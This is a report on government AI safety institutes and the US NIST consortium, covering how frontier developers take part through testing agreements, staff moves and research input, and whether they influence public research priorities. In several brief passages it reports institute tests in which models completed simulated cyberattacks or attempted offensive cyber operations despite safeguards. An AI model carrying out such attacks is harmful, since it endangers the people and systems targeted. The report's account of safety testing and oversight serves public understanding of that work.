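# Frontier AI developers in government AI safety consortia and institutes, and their influence on public research priorities

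## Safety institutes, consortia and the question of who sets their research

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems, usually without power to regulate them. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Japan, Canada, Singapore and others followed, and China presented a counterpart in February 2025.

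Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They take part in this public work by letting government scientists test models before release, joining research consortia, co-writing papers, helping pay for grants and commenting on draft plans. Some senior institute staff used to work for them. Institutes could do little without this help, because the companies own the systems they study. But developers have a commercial interest in which dangers a government looks for and what it proposes to do about them. This raises the question of who decides what the institutes study, and whether the developers' involvement has influenced those decisions.

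### What an institute is, and why governments wanted one

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three were technical organisations inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI. They had no regulatory powers, so they had to ask companies to cooperate, whereas a regulator can order a company to act and punish it for refusing. The European Union's AI Office is closer to a regulator because it oversees the AI Act, which obliges providers of general-purpose models to supply technical documentation, assess risks and report serious incidents.

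The UK institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), describes a body that "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, likewise provides only for voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards.

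The British department argued that government needed such a body because it had to understand the technology before it could make good policy. Only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, mostly inside the companies that had built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard. Tests that involved national security required secret knowledge that only governments hold.

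Developers were involved before the British institute existed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the three executives. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, technology secretary Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee that an existing government taskforce would become the institute, which Sunak had announced on 26 October. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presents the launch as Britain's contribution to a collaboration on safety testing that world leaders and developers had agreed at Bletchley.

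Three years later, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks. The minister also described several weeks of talks with the developers and the US government to keep the institute's access to models before release. Ministers want an institute so that they don't have to rely on the developers' own claims, but its most important work requires the developers' consent.

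The American and British bodies have changed their names, and the British institute has also moved to a different department. The four bodies below, one of them Chinese, are not all of the same type.

| Body | Names and dates | Parent | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | AI Safety Institute (November 2023); Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025); CAISSI (autumn 2026) | NIST, Department of Commerce | Tests models by voluntary agreement; helps write voluntary standards |
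| NIST AI Consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium, AISIC (February 2024); NIST AI Consortium (2026) | NIST, Department of Commerce | None over developers; a membership body for research |
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute (November 2023); AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; Cabinet Office since July 2026 | Tests models by voluntary agreement; no say over releases |
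| CnAISDA | China AI Safety and Development Association (February 2025) | No single parent known; a network of eight institutions | None known |

The British move came when ministers divided the science department's work among other departments (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). The American renamings followed a change of administration. The name may change again, because bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST.

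China's AI safety institute, CnAISDA, is unusual. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), written days before the launch event, found no clear sign that it was a formal government office. CnAISDA brought together eight existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, some of them under ministries, with Tsinghua University as the main contact. None of the eight was a commercial developer.

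### Six ways a developer can take part

A company that joins a consortium contributes staff time and expertise, and sometimes tools or data, to working groups alongside universities, nonprofits and other firms. The relaunched American consortium has six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation, according to NIST, and The National (2026) reported that the agency was calling for new members. The usual contract in the United States is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which outside organisations do research with a federal laboratory. A member learns early how measurement methods are developing and can argue for methods that suit its own models and procedures.

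Model access agreements matter most to testing. Under these agreements, a company lets an institute use a model, often before release, and may share technical details about how it built the model or its safeguards. Some are memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of intended cooperation and usually not legally binding. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported American agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release as well as "targeted research". In return, a company gets expert testing that it could not easily buy, some of it from people with access to secret intelligence, and can tell customers that a government has examined its model. It also keeps bargaining power because it can decline to renew a voluntary agreement.

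Staff move from companies to institutes either on secondment or as new hires. On secondment, a person works at the institute for a time while still employed by the company. The company temporarily gives up an expert, who returns knowing how government thinks. The British department planned for secondments in 2023 and thanked companies that had already offered people. When an institute hires a former employee, by contrast, the company has not chosen to contribute anything and may well regret the loss. The AI Security Institute lists Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, as its chief technology officer. It also lists a chief scientist and a research director who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Any benefit to a developer from such hires is indirect, in that the officials already know its methods and may share its view of which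 problems are urgent.

In joint research, company and government scientists design a study together and usually co-author the paper. The company contributes researchers, computing power and knowledge of unpublished methods. It gets findings it can use, the credibility of a government co-author, and a say in choosing the research question.

In co-funding, a developer adds money or computing credits to a public grant programme. It gains research that it does not have to manage, and some goodwill. Whether it gains any control depends on the programme's rules, above all on whether funders help write the call for proposals or choose the winners.

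A submission is a written comment on a draft plan or guideline. Of the six channels, it takes the fewest company resources, and anyone else can send one too. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra ability an AI system gives a person attempting a task. A company can win changes in wording, such as a narrower definition or the inclusion of a method it already uses. Where agencies publish the comments they receive, outsiders can compare each request with the final text, which is rarely possible with the other five channels.

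### Testing models and limiting them

Much of the argument about developer influence is about a choice between two approaches to risk. One is evaluation, which means testing a model to measure what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of cyber tasks, and the model became the second to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. Under the British department's definition, an evaluation has no pass mark and sets no conditions for release. It gives companies and governments better information for their own decisions.

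A structural constraint limits the building or release of AI regardless of how a particular model scores on tests. Examples include licensing, liability for harm, a halt to training and a cap on computing power. Suppose governments agreed that nobody may use more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train a single model. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and running at 40 per cent of capacity, performs 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and would reach the cap in about 29 days. An inspector could enforce the cap without test scores, but would need to know how many chips there are, who holds them, how hard they ran, and whether several modest jobs were really one large job spread over different sites.

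The two approaches therefore require different research. Testing for dangerous cyber ability requires realistic attack scenarios, human experts to set a baseline, techniques for drawing out everything a model can do and, above all, access to the model itself. Verifying a cap on computing power requires tamper-resistant hardware and a way to prove what a chip computed without exposing trade secrets. Chip designers, data-centre operators and arms-control inspectors know more about these problems than most people who train language models, so an institute that has hired for one kind of work will be slow to take up the other.

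Evaluation research could also serve a constraint if a licensing authority granted licences based on test results. The British department wrote in 2023 that evaluations alone would not be sufficient, and it listed methods for verifying compliance with regulation among the institute's possible projects. In October 2026, Narayan went a little further and said that the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help to verify claims about AI development. A cap on computing power would need something close to this, although the minister proposed no cap.

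The following month, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, proposed four international guardrails, none of which limits how large a model a company may train. They include openness from developers about risks and outside experts able to check how developers manage them. On the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems. That warning could support doing more research on the methods, or not building the systems until the methods exist. Developers have a large stake in which reading an institute acts on.

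### What capture means for a body without rules to bend

Capture happens when a public body comes to serve the interests, or adopt the outlook, of the industry it deals with. The idea comes from the study of regulated industries. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that firms often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit. A safety institute has no rules to relax or fines to waive, but a developer might still want it to direct public money to some risks ahead of others, or to accept the developer's preferred methods as evidence of safety. A developer might also hope that a working voluntary arrangement will make legislation look unnecessary. Araujo and colleagues reported this last worry among critics. Their own view was that being inside government probably lowered the danger of capture compared with an industry-led body, but they still counted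 the relationship with industry among the institutes' main challenges.

Companies can capture a public body through material inducements such as grants, free computing power or the prospect of a much better-paid job later. The British institute's budget of £66 million a year and its priority access to public supercomputers seem to protect it fairly well as an organisation. Its individual staff may be less protected, because the obvious private employers for people with their skills are the developers whose models they test.

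It is hard for an institute to overcome developers' control of information by spending more, because no budget entitles it to see an unreleased model. If a developer decides which version the testers get, for how many days, and what they may publish afterwards, it shapes the findings without offering anyone an inducement. Even officials who behave impeccably can end up studying only what the company was willing to show.

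Another form of influence is shared outlook, which scholars of financial regulation call cultural capture. People who trained in the same laboratories and read the same papers tend to find the same questions interesting. Araujo and colleagues note that safety evaluation took off in industry and a few nonprofit research groups in late 2022 and early 2023, before any institute existed. Recruits from those organizations would have brought the method with them. This form is the hardest to establish because the people involved sincerely hold their views, and the views may be correct.

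### Telling influence from mirroring

Participation, influence and mirroring are separate findings, and proving one does not prove the others. Participation is the easiest to prove, because a signed agreement, a membership list, a payroll record or the author line of a paper is enough. The Prime Minister's telephone calls to Amodei and Hassabis in November 2026 were also a form of participation, though an informal one.

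Mirroring is a close match between the priorities of a public body and those of developers, whatever its cause. It can be observed by comparing two published agendas and counting the topics they share, preferably including those both leave out. For example, the American institute's focus areas in March 2026 included spreading AI through the US economy and shaping the international environment in favour of American AI (NIST, 2026). Its current page describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" in government and gives it the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Developers would have little reason to object to any of these priorities. But according to The National, the 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal the previous administration's AI order as a hindrance to innovation. An elected government pursuing its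 own programme would explain the match without any influence from the companies.

A developer has influenced a public body's research priorities if the body would have chosen differently without the developer. Matching priorities cannot establish this, since the two organisations may face the same threat, recruit from the same small field or answer to the same ministers. Sometimes the developer has followed the public body's priorities.

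The order of events provides better evidence of influence. If a draft plan omits a topic, a developer asks for it, and the final plan includes it, there is a reasonable case that the developer influenced the plan. The case is stronger if the new text reproduces something peculiar to that developer's request, and weaker if universities and civil society groups asked for the same change. Minutes or correspondence that give the officials' reasons are better still. Where documents are missing, comparisons can help. An agenda that shifts when a company withdraws access suggests influence, but the case is weaker if an institute with little developer contact reaches the same agenda.

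All of these checks work best on documented changes. If an official never proposes a study because they expect the developer to refuse access to the model, there is no draft to compare. Published agendas would not reveal such a case, though interviews might.

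## The US consortium run by NIST

The NIST AI Consortium had 187 members in October 2026. Frontier developers belong to it alongside banks, universities, defence contractors and civil rights groups. NIST has published its calls for members since 2023, so readers can compare the consortium's stated aims from year to year. It has published far less about what members do after joining.

### From the first call to the 2026 relaunch

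President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Three days later, NIST published a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, inviting organisations to help build a "new measurement science" for AI. NIST's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), lists nine tasks, including guidelines that industry could turn into standards, benchmarks for capabilities that might cause harm, methods for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and tools for authenticating digital content. NIST (2023) asked for letters of interest by 2 December. It had received more than 600 by mid-January, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023).

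Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024, with more than 200 members. NIST described it as the largest collection of AI test and evaluation teams to date, and VentureBeat named Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere among the participants. Membership had passed 280 by June, when NIST (2024) listed five working groups. The members met only online until December, according to GW Engineering's *GW TAI Hosts Reception for U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium* (2025). They then held a plenary at the University of Maryland, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* reported more than 290 members.

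NIST expected to take new applications in 2025, but its next call for members came on 29 May 2026, under a different president. NIST renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium and tied its work to President Trump's Executive Order 14179 and to America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 policy document (NIST, 2026). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the new name and scope followed from a recommendation in that plan. The agency expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that the groups had done little for some time.

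### How an organisation joins

An organisation applies by sending a letter of interest that describes the role it wants, its expertise and any products or data it would contribute. NIST estimates that the current form takes about five minutes. The agency has promised since 2023 to choose members on a first-come, first-served basis, but this cannot fully explain who got in, because NIST received more than 600 letters and began with little more than a third of that number of members. The 2023 notice sets no limit on numbers and lists no scoring criteria. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agency now also screens every applicant under internal procedures, so officials have more discretion than the first-come, first-served rule implies.

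Successful applicants sign a CRADA. NIST gives the template to qualifying applicants, and its notices and FAQ pages set out several of the terms:

- Members contribute technical expertise. They may also bring models, data, products, infrastructure or space for meetings.
- Everyone who works on consortium research for a member must appear by name in that member's CRADA, even if the person helps only informally or for a short time.
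- The CRADA contains provisions on intellectual property, but NIST does not treat anything in a letter of interest as proprietary.
- NIST does not promise to use what a member submits.
- Under the 2026 amendment, members may describe the consortium in public only in a paragraph that NIST has written. They may repost NIST's own announcements, and they must send the draft of any opinion article to the agency for clearance.

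At the launch, VentureBeat reported an annual fee of $1,000, too little to give rich members an advantage over poor ones. Staff time costs much more, and the 2023 notice contains no offer to pay for it. A frontier developer with a large evaluation team could put someone in every group, whereas a small nonprofit might have to choose one. NIST also had reason to welcome large companies' contributions. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led work on machine learning ethics at Twitter, told VentureBeat that the safety institute was an "unfunded mandate", created by executive order without any money.

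### Who decides what the groups study

NIST formally controls the consortium. Its officials wrote the nine tasks of 2023 before anyone had joined, and the executive order had already set many of the priorities. According to the agency's current joining page, NIST selected the focus areas based on "current domestic priorities", and activities may change when the government's priorities do. The announcements of the 2024 and 2026 groups do not name any chairs. NIST alone will choose which members take part in any research related to national security, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice.

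Members have more influence inside the task groups. One of the 2026 groups will identify and rank the open questions in evaluation science, using input from different kinds of organisation. Another will write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST then passes to private standards bodies. A developer could affect public research, without any formal power over it, by persuading the first group to rank its preferred question highest or by getting its own test procedure into a zero draft. Zoe Szajnfarber, who directs a trustworthy AI programme at George Washington University, said that many members belonged because they wanted to "co-create the early governance structures" for AI, as GW Engineering reported.

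A university has the same opportunity as a company here, although only a developer can argue from knowledge of its own unreleased models.

### Five working groups and six task groups

The table sets the five groups of 2024 beside the six that NIST announced in May 2026.

| Year | Group | Task | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Risk management for generative AI | Guidance on managing risks, including a template for voluntary reporting | Risk management and documentation |
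| 2024 | Synthetic content | Watermarking and authenticating content made by AI | Content authentication |
| 2024 | Capability evaluations | Guidelines for finding out what models can do | Testing |
| 2024 | Red-teaming | Guidelines for attacking systems to find weaknesses | Testing |
| 2024 | Safety and security | Guidelines for safe and secure models | Safeguards |
| 2026 | Zero drafts on testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Early standards for checking whether a system meets its requirements | Testing |
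| 2026 | Annotation for AI risks and validity | A toolkit for assessing risks and impacts | Measurement |
| 2026 | AI evaluation and measurement methods | Ranking the gaps and open questions in evaluation science | Measurement |
| 2026 | Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks, for intelligence analysts | Fixing model weaknesses |
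| 2026 | AI documentation cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | Documentation |
| 2026 | Chemical and biological security | Sharing approaches to evaluation in these fields | Testing |

Three of the five original groups dealt with measurement, testing or documentation, counting the risk management group because of its reporting template. In 2026, five of the six do. The exception is BENGAL, which NIST runs with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The consortium has therefore moved further towards evaluation since its relaunch, although percentages would be misleading with so few groups.

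None of the eleven groups focuses on a structural constraint, and neither does any item in the wider list of possible focus areas in PolicyRisk's summary, which ranges from agriculture and forensic science to monitoring AI systems after release. The closest item, high-security data centres, concerns protecting AI hardware and models, not limiting how much computing anyone may use.

Developers need not have caused this focus on measurement. NIST is a measurement agency with no power to license or forbid, and it committed the consortium to measurement in a notice published before the consortium had any members. If companies shaped that choice, they did so earlier, when the White House was writing the executive order. NIST has not kept out people who want stricter limits either. The current member list includes the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter calling for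 a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, although no group in the consortium is assigned to study how a pause would work.

### The removal of safety and fairness language

In early March 2025 NIST sent members a revised CRADA. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reported that the agency had told scientists working with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The previous agreement had strongly encouraged technical work on models that discriminate by gender, race, age or economic position.

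NIST issued the instruction, and Biometric Update presented it as the agency's response to Executive Order 14179, which President Trump had signed on 23 January. The article names no official who gave the order and no company that asked for the change. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among the loudest critics of the administration's policy and called it a "witch hunt in academia", but Meta's position can't be inferred from his opinion. The timing suggests that the change came from the White House, since NIST rewrote its agreement to match about six weeks after the new president revoked the old policy.

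Since 2023, NIST has described the consortium's purpose in nearly the same sentence, but with a different ending each time. In the first notice, the new measurement science was to promote "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The AI Action Plan, in the passage that NIST quoted to its advisory committee in March 2026, shortened this to "the development of AI". The ending was "the development and use of AI" in the May 2026 notice and "the development of super intelligence" on the joining page by October.

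In the same period, NIST shortened its list of the expertise it wants from members from seventeen areas to eleven. It removed AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods (which study how people and institutions use a system). It added one area, security vulnerabilities.

The consortium's work has changed less than its vocabulary. NIST restarted the chemical and biological group, which works on a central concern of AI safety, and the annotation group still produces tools for assessing risks and impacts. Research on discrimination has fared worse. BENGAL's full name still includes the word "bias", but NIST's description of the group covers leaks, errors and attacks, and omits unequal treatment of people. Developers may have welcomed some of these changes and regretted others. Their written submissions show what they told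 the government they wanted.

### Who belonged in 2024 and who belongs now

NIST's inaugural member list of February 2024 has 225 lines, and the list it updated on 20 October 2026 has 190. Counting each organisation once reduces these to 222 and 187, because the first list has two entries each for Humane Intelligence, the University of Oklahoma and the University at Buffalo, and the second has two each for Duquesne, Albany and Buffalo. A member that changed its name between the two lists counts as the same member, as does a university that appears through a different department.

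In the table, frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Universities include their research centres. Trade and professional bodies are associations of companies or practitioners, while think tanks, campaign groups and nonprofit research organisations count as civil society. Hospitals and health insurers count as firms, and a subsidiary such as GitHub counts separately from its parent. Some members could fit two types, so small differences between types mean little.

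| Type of member | February 2024 | October 2026 | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Other firms | 114 | 93 | 60 |
| Universities | 36 | 41 | 28 |
| Civil society and nonprofit research | 44 | 28 | 22 |
| Trade and professional bodies | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| Unions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Government bodies | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 222 | 187 | 132 |

All five frontier developers on the first list are still members, and xAI has joined them under the name SpaceXAI. The only union, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, was a provisional member in 2024 and is no longer listed. Civil society groups fell from 20 to 15 per cent of members. Those missing in 2026 include the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Data & Society, UnidosUS and the education fund of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI and the Center for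 Democracy and Technology remain, and Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum are new.

Half of the civil society members on the first list are missing from the second, but so are 47 per cent of the other firms, so the figures do not support the view that companies pushed out their critics. The gap between the two groups opened because more firms joined. The 2026 list has 33 other firms that were not on the first, such as Boeing, Oracle and Lockheed Martin, and six new civil society members. Companies and trade or professional bodies together made up 62 per cent of the membership on both dates, and universities took most of the share that civil society lost.

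NIST did not necessarily exclude the organisations missing from the current list. Existing members had to sign an amendment in 2026 to stay, and NIST sent drafts to all original members with active agreements. An organisation might have refused the new terms, overlooked the email, or still been waiting for NIST to correct a mistake in the draft. Some organisations missing from the list work with NIST in other ways. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit and founding member, is not on the October list, but in March 2026 NIST named it among the outside groups that had research or data agreements with the US institute. New names on the list are just as hard to interpret, because some of these organisations may have joined during 2024, when the consortium grew to more than 290 members.

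### What developers are known to have done

NIST's report of the December 2024 plenary is the fullest public account of the groups' work. Members presented a template that organisations could use to report voluntarily how they manage the risks of generative AI. They also presented work on evaluating whether a model would help someone misuse chemistry or biology, which covered capability assessment, threat modelling and evaluation methods. A third presentation covered safeguards against deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as an online service. All three directly concern frontier developers, who would fill in the template, have their models evaluated and build the safeguards. But NIST did not name the organisations that did the work or gave the presentations.

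Nothing else on the public record fills the gap. FedScoop found in May 2026 that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it had been unclear from the start what the consortium was doing. In comments to NIST on its tasks under the Biden order, Microsoft wrote that it was "keen to support" that work, including through the consortium, but the comments don't show what its staff did afterwards.

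In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but the 2026 terms make it harder for outsiders to follow. Members may not describe their own part in the work beyond the approved paragraph, and only members receive the complete list of activities. Every participant must be named in a CRADA, so NIST has a register of the developer employees in the consortium. If NIST published that register by task group, along with the groups' drafts, outsiders could check whether a developer's proposal changed a text. They may first be able to do this with the zero drafts, since NIST has released outlines of two of them for public comment.

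Until then, the evidence shows that developers participate but does not establish influence in either direction. Developers give the government access to their models outside the consortium. In the same March 2026 presentation, NIST listed that access under separate memoranda of understanding with three frontier laboratories. It listed private benchmarks and company data on how AI is spreading under CRADAs and data agreements, including the agreement that consortium members sign.

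## The US institute's agreements with individual developers

The US institute signed the first two of these memoranda in August 2024, one with OpenAI and the other with Anthropic. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with five frontier developers. Over the following months the White House gave other agencies the lead on a new testing process, reportedly stopped the institute from publishing reports on the models it tested, and signed a separate safety pact with the companies.

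### What the agreements provide

Under the 2024 agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover every frontier developer.

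The institute reduced the second gap on 5 May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was then the only one of the six frontier developers without an agreement. The agency also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. Neither statement listed the changed terms, so it is unclear whether the two companies gained or lost by the renegotiation.

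Developers frequently give the institute versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The public version of a model will usually refuse to help plan a cyberattack, and testers who get only refusals learn little about what the model could do without its safeguards. That ability matters if someone later steals the model or finds a way around its protections. The agreements also cover joint research and information-sharing, and they allow tests in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the institute convenes from national security experts at several agencies.

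The agreements are voluntary. NIST described their purpose as "driving voluntary product improvements", so a developer that dislikes a finding may release the model anyway.

The agency's announcement does not specify who chooses the individual tests or who may publish the results. The government sets the general subject, since the commerce secretary's directives shaped the renegotiated terms, but the testers depend on the developer to provide the model and remove its safeguards. The institute published some of its findings until June 2026, when officials outside it intervened.

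### More than 40 evaluations, with a focus on national security

By 5 May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not list the evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how the total divides among companies, how long a typical evaluation took or how often a developer changed a model as a result.

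The institute does this work on a small budget. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. If the institute spent the whole sum on two evaluations a month, it would have roughly $400,000 for each, but it also has to pay for its work on standards.

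The focus on national security goes back at least to June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The renamed body would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure. Axios noted that observers had expected it to shift from safety to acceleration. CAISI nevertheless continued to test models, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Congressional Research Service identified a broader shift in federal policy, from making AI systems behave in line with human values to protecting them against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

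The focus on national security suits developers in that it leaves out everyday harms, such as discrimination or bad medical advice, over which customers might sue. But it also exposes them to regulation, because an agency that finds a threat to national security has much stronger grounds for restricting a product than one that finds a biased answer. The documents attribute the focus to the commerce secretary and the White House, and none mentions a request from a company.

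### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the institute. The appointment collapsed within days, and accounts differ on how.

The Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), cited people who spoke anonymously about private conversations. It reported that Burns started work on a Monday and that the White House forced the new director out that Thursday because of the connection with Anthropic. According to the Commerce Department, Mitchell reported that week, Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose someone else. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's article first reported that Burns would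 leave the institute, but that claim was later removed, according to a note at the end.

The two versions conflict mainly over who made the decision and why. Their dates are easier to reconcile, because someone four days into a government job may well still be completing the paperwork. The department gave no reason. The other version's reason comes only from unnamed people, but the circumstances make it plausible. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cited. The government apparently still wanted the company's technology, though it would not let a former Anthropic employee run the office that tests such models.

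The department chose Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned on 20 July, about three months later. A Commerce official then told Axios, in *Scoop*, that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April statement had introduced him as the next director with no mention of a time limit. Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as NIST's director on 30 June, also became acting head of the institute. Axios reported that the department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks, but the department had not done so by 8 November.

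### Executive Order 14409 and a second testing process

While the institute was changing directors, officials elsewhere were designing another way to test models. They were prompted by Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that in late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity, held one meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies and another with their trade groups. The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI systems that federal, state and local governments use.

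President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a two-part process.

The first part is a classified set of benchmarks that measure a model's ability in cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The second part is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners.

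This part of the order mentions NIST only by listing its director among the officials to be consulted. The order doesn't name the institute.

| | Institute's agreements, May 2026 | Framework under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead body | CAISI, within NIST | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Subject of tests | National security capabilities and risks | Cyber capabilities |
| Access to models | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
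| Choice of tests | Not disclosed | The lead agencies develop the benchmarks; the NSA director decides which models are covered |
| Results | Some published until June 2026 | Classified process; agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary; the order does not authorise licensing or preclearance |

The Congressional Research Service said the voluntary framework could fall short if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Participating companies might face more probing questions about how they had built and trained their models.

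The White House has kept the framework private, so little more is known about it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that officials had met the deadline but would not disclose what they had agreed. The next day the White House held staff-level meetings with companies to review the text, and according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would get the details. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

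Some in the industry objected too. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that firms that were not briefed would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about, and quoted a critic who called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. She argued that the work belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

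### The order to stop publishing

A week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the account. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and the instruction came amid worry that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The institute would go on testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that the institute was already doing.

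Security is a reasonable argument for withholding some results, because a detailed report of how a model found a software flaw may help an attacker repeat the method. That argument is weaker for summary scores, or for a finding that a developer's safeguards failed. If an office publishes nothing about a model, the developer's own account remains the main one available.

The halt seems to have been incomplete. In July the institute and its British counterpart released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt, or approved this one report. The Associated Press said in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad if it covers the whole period since June.

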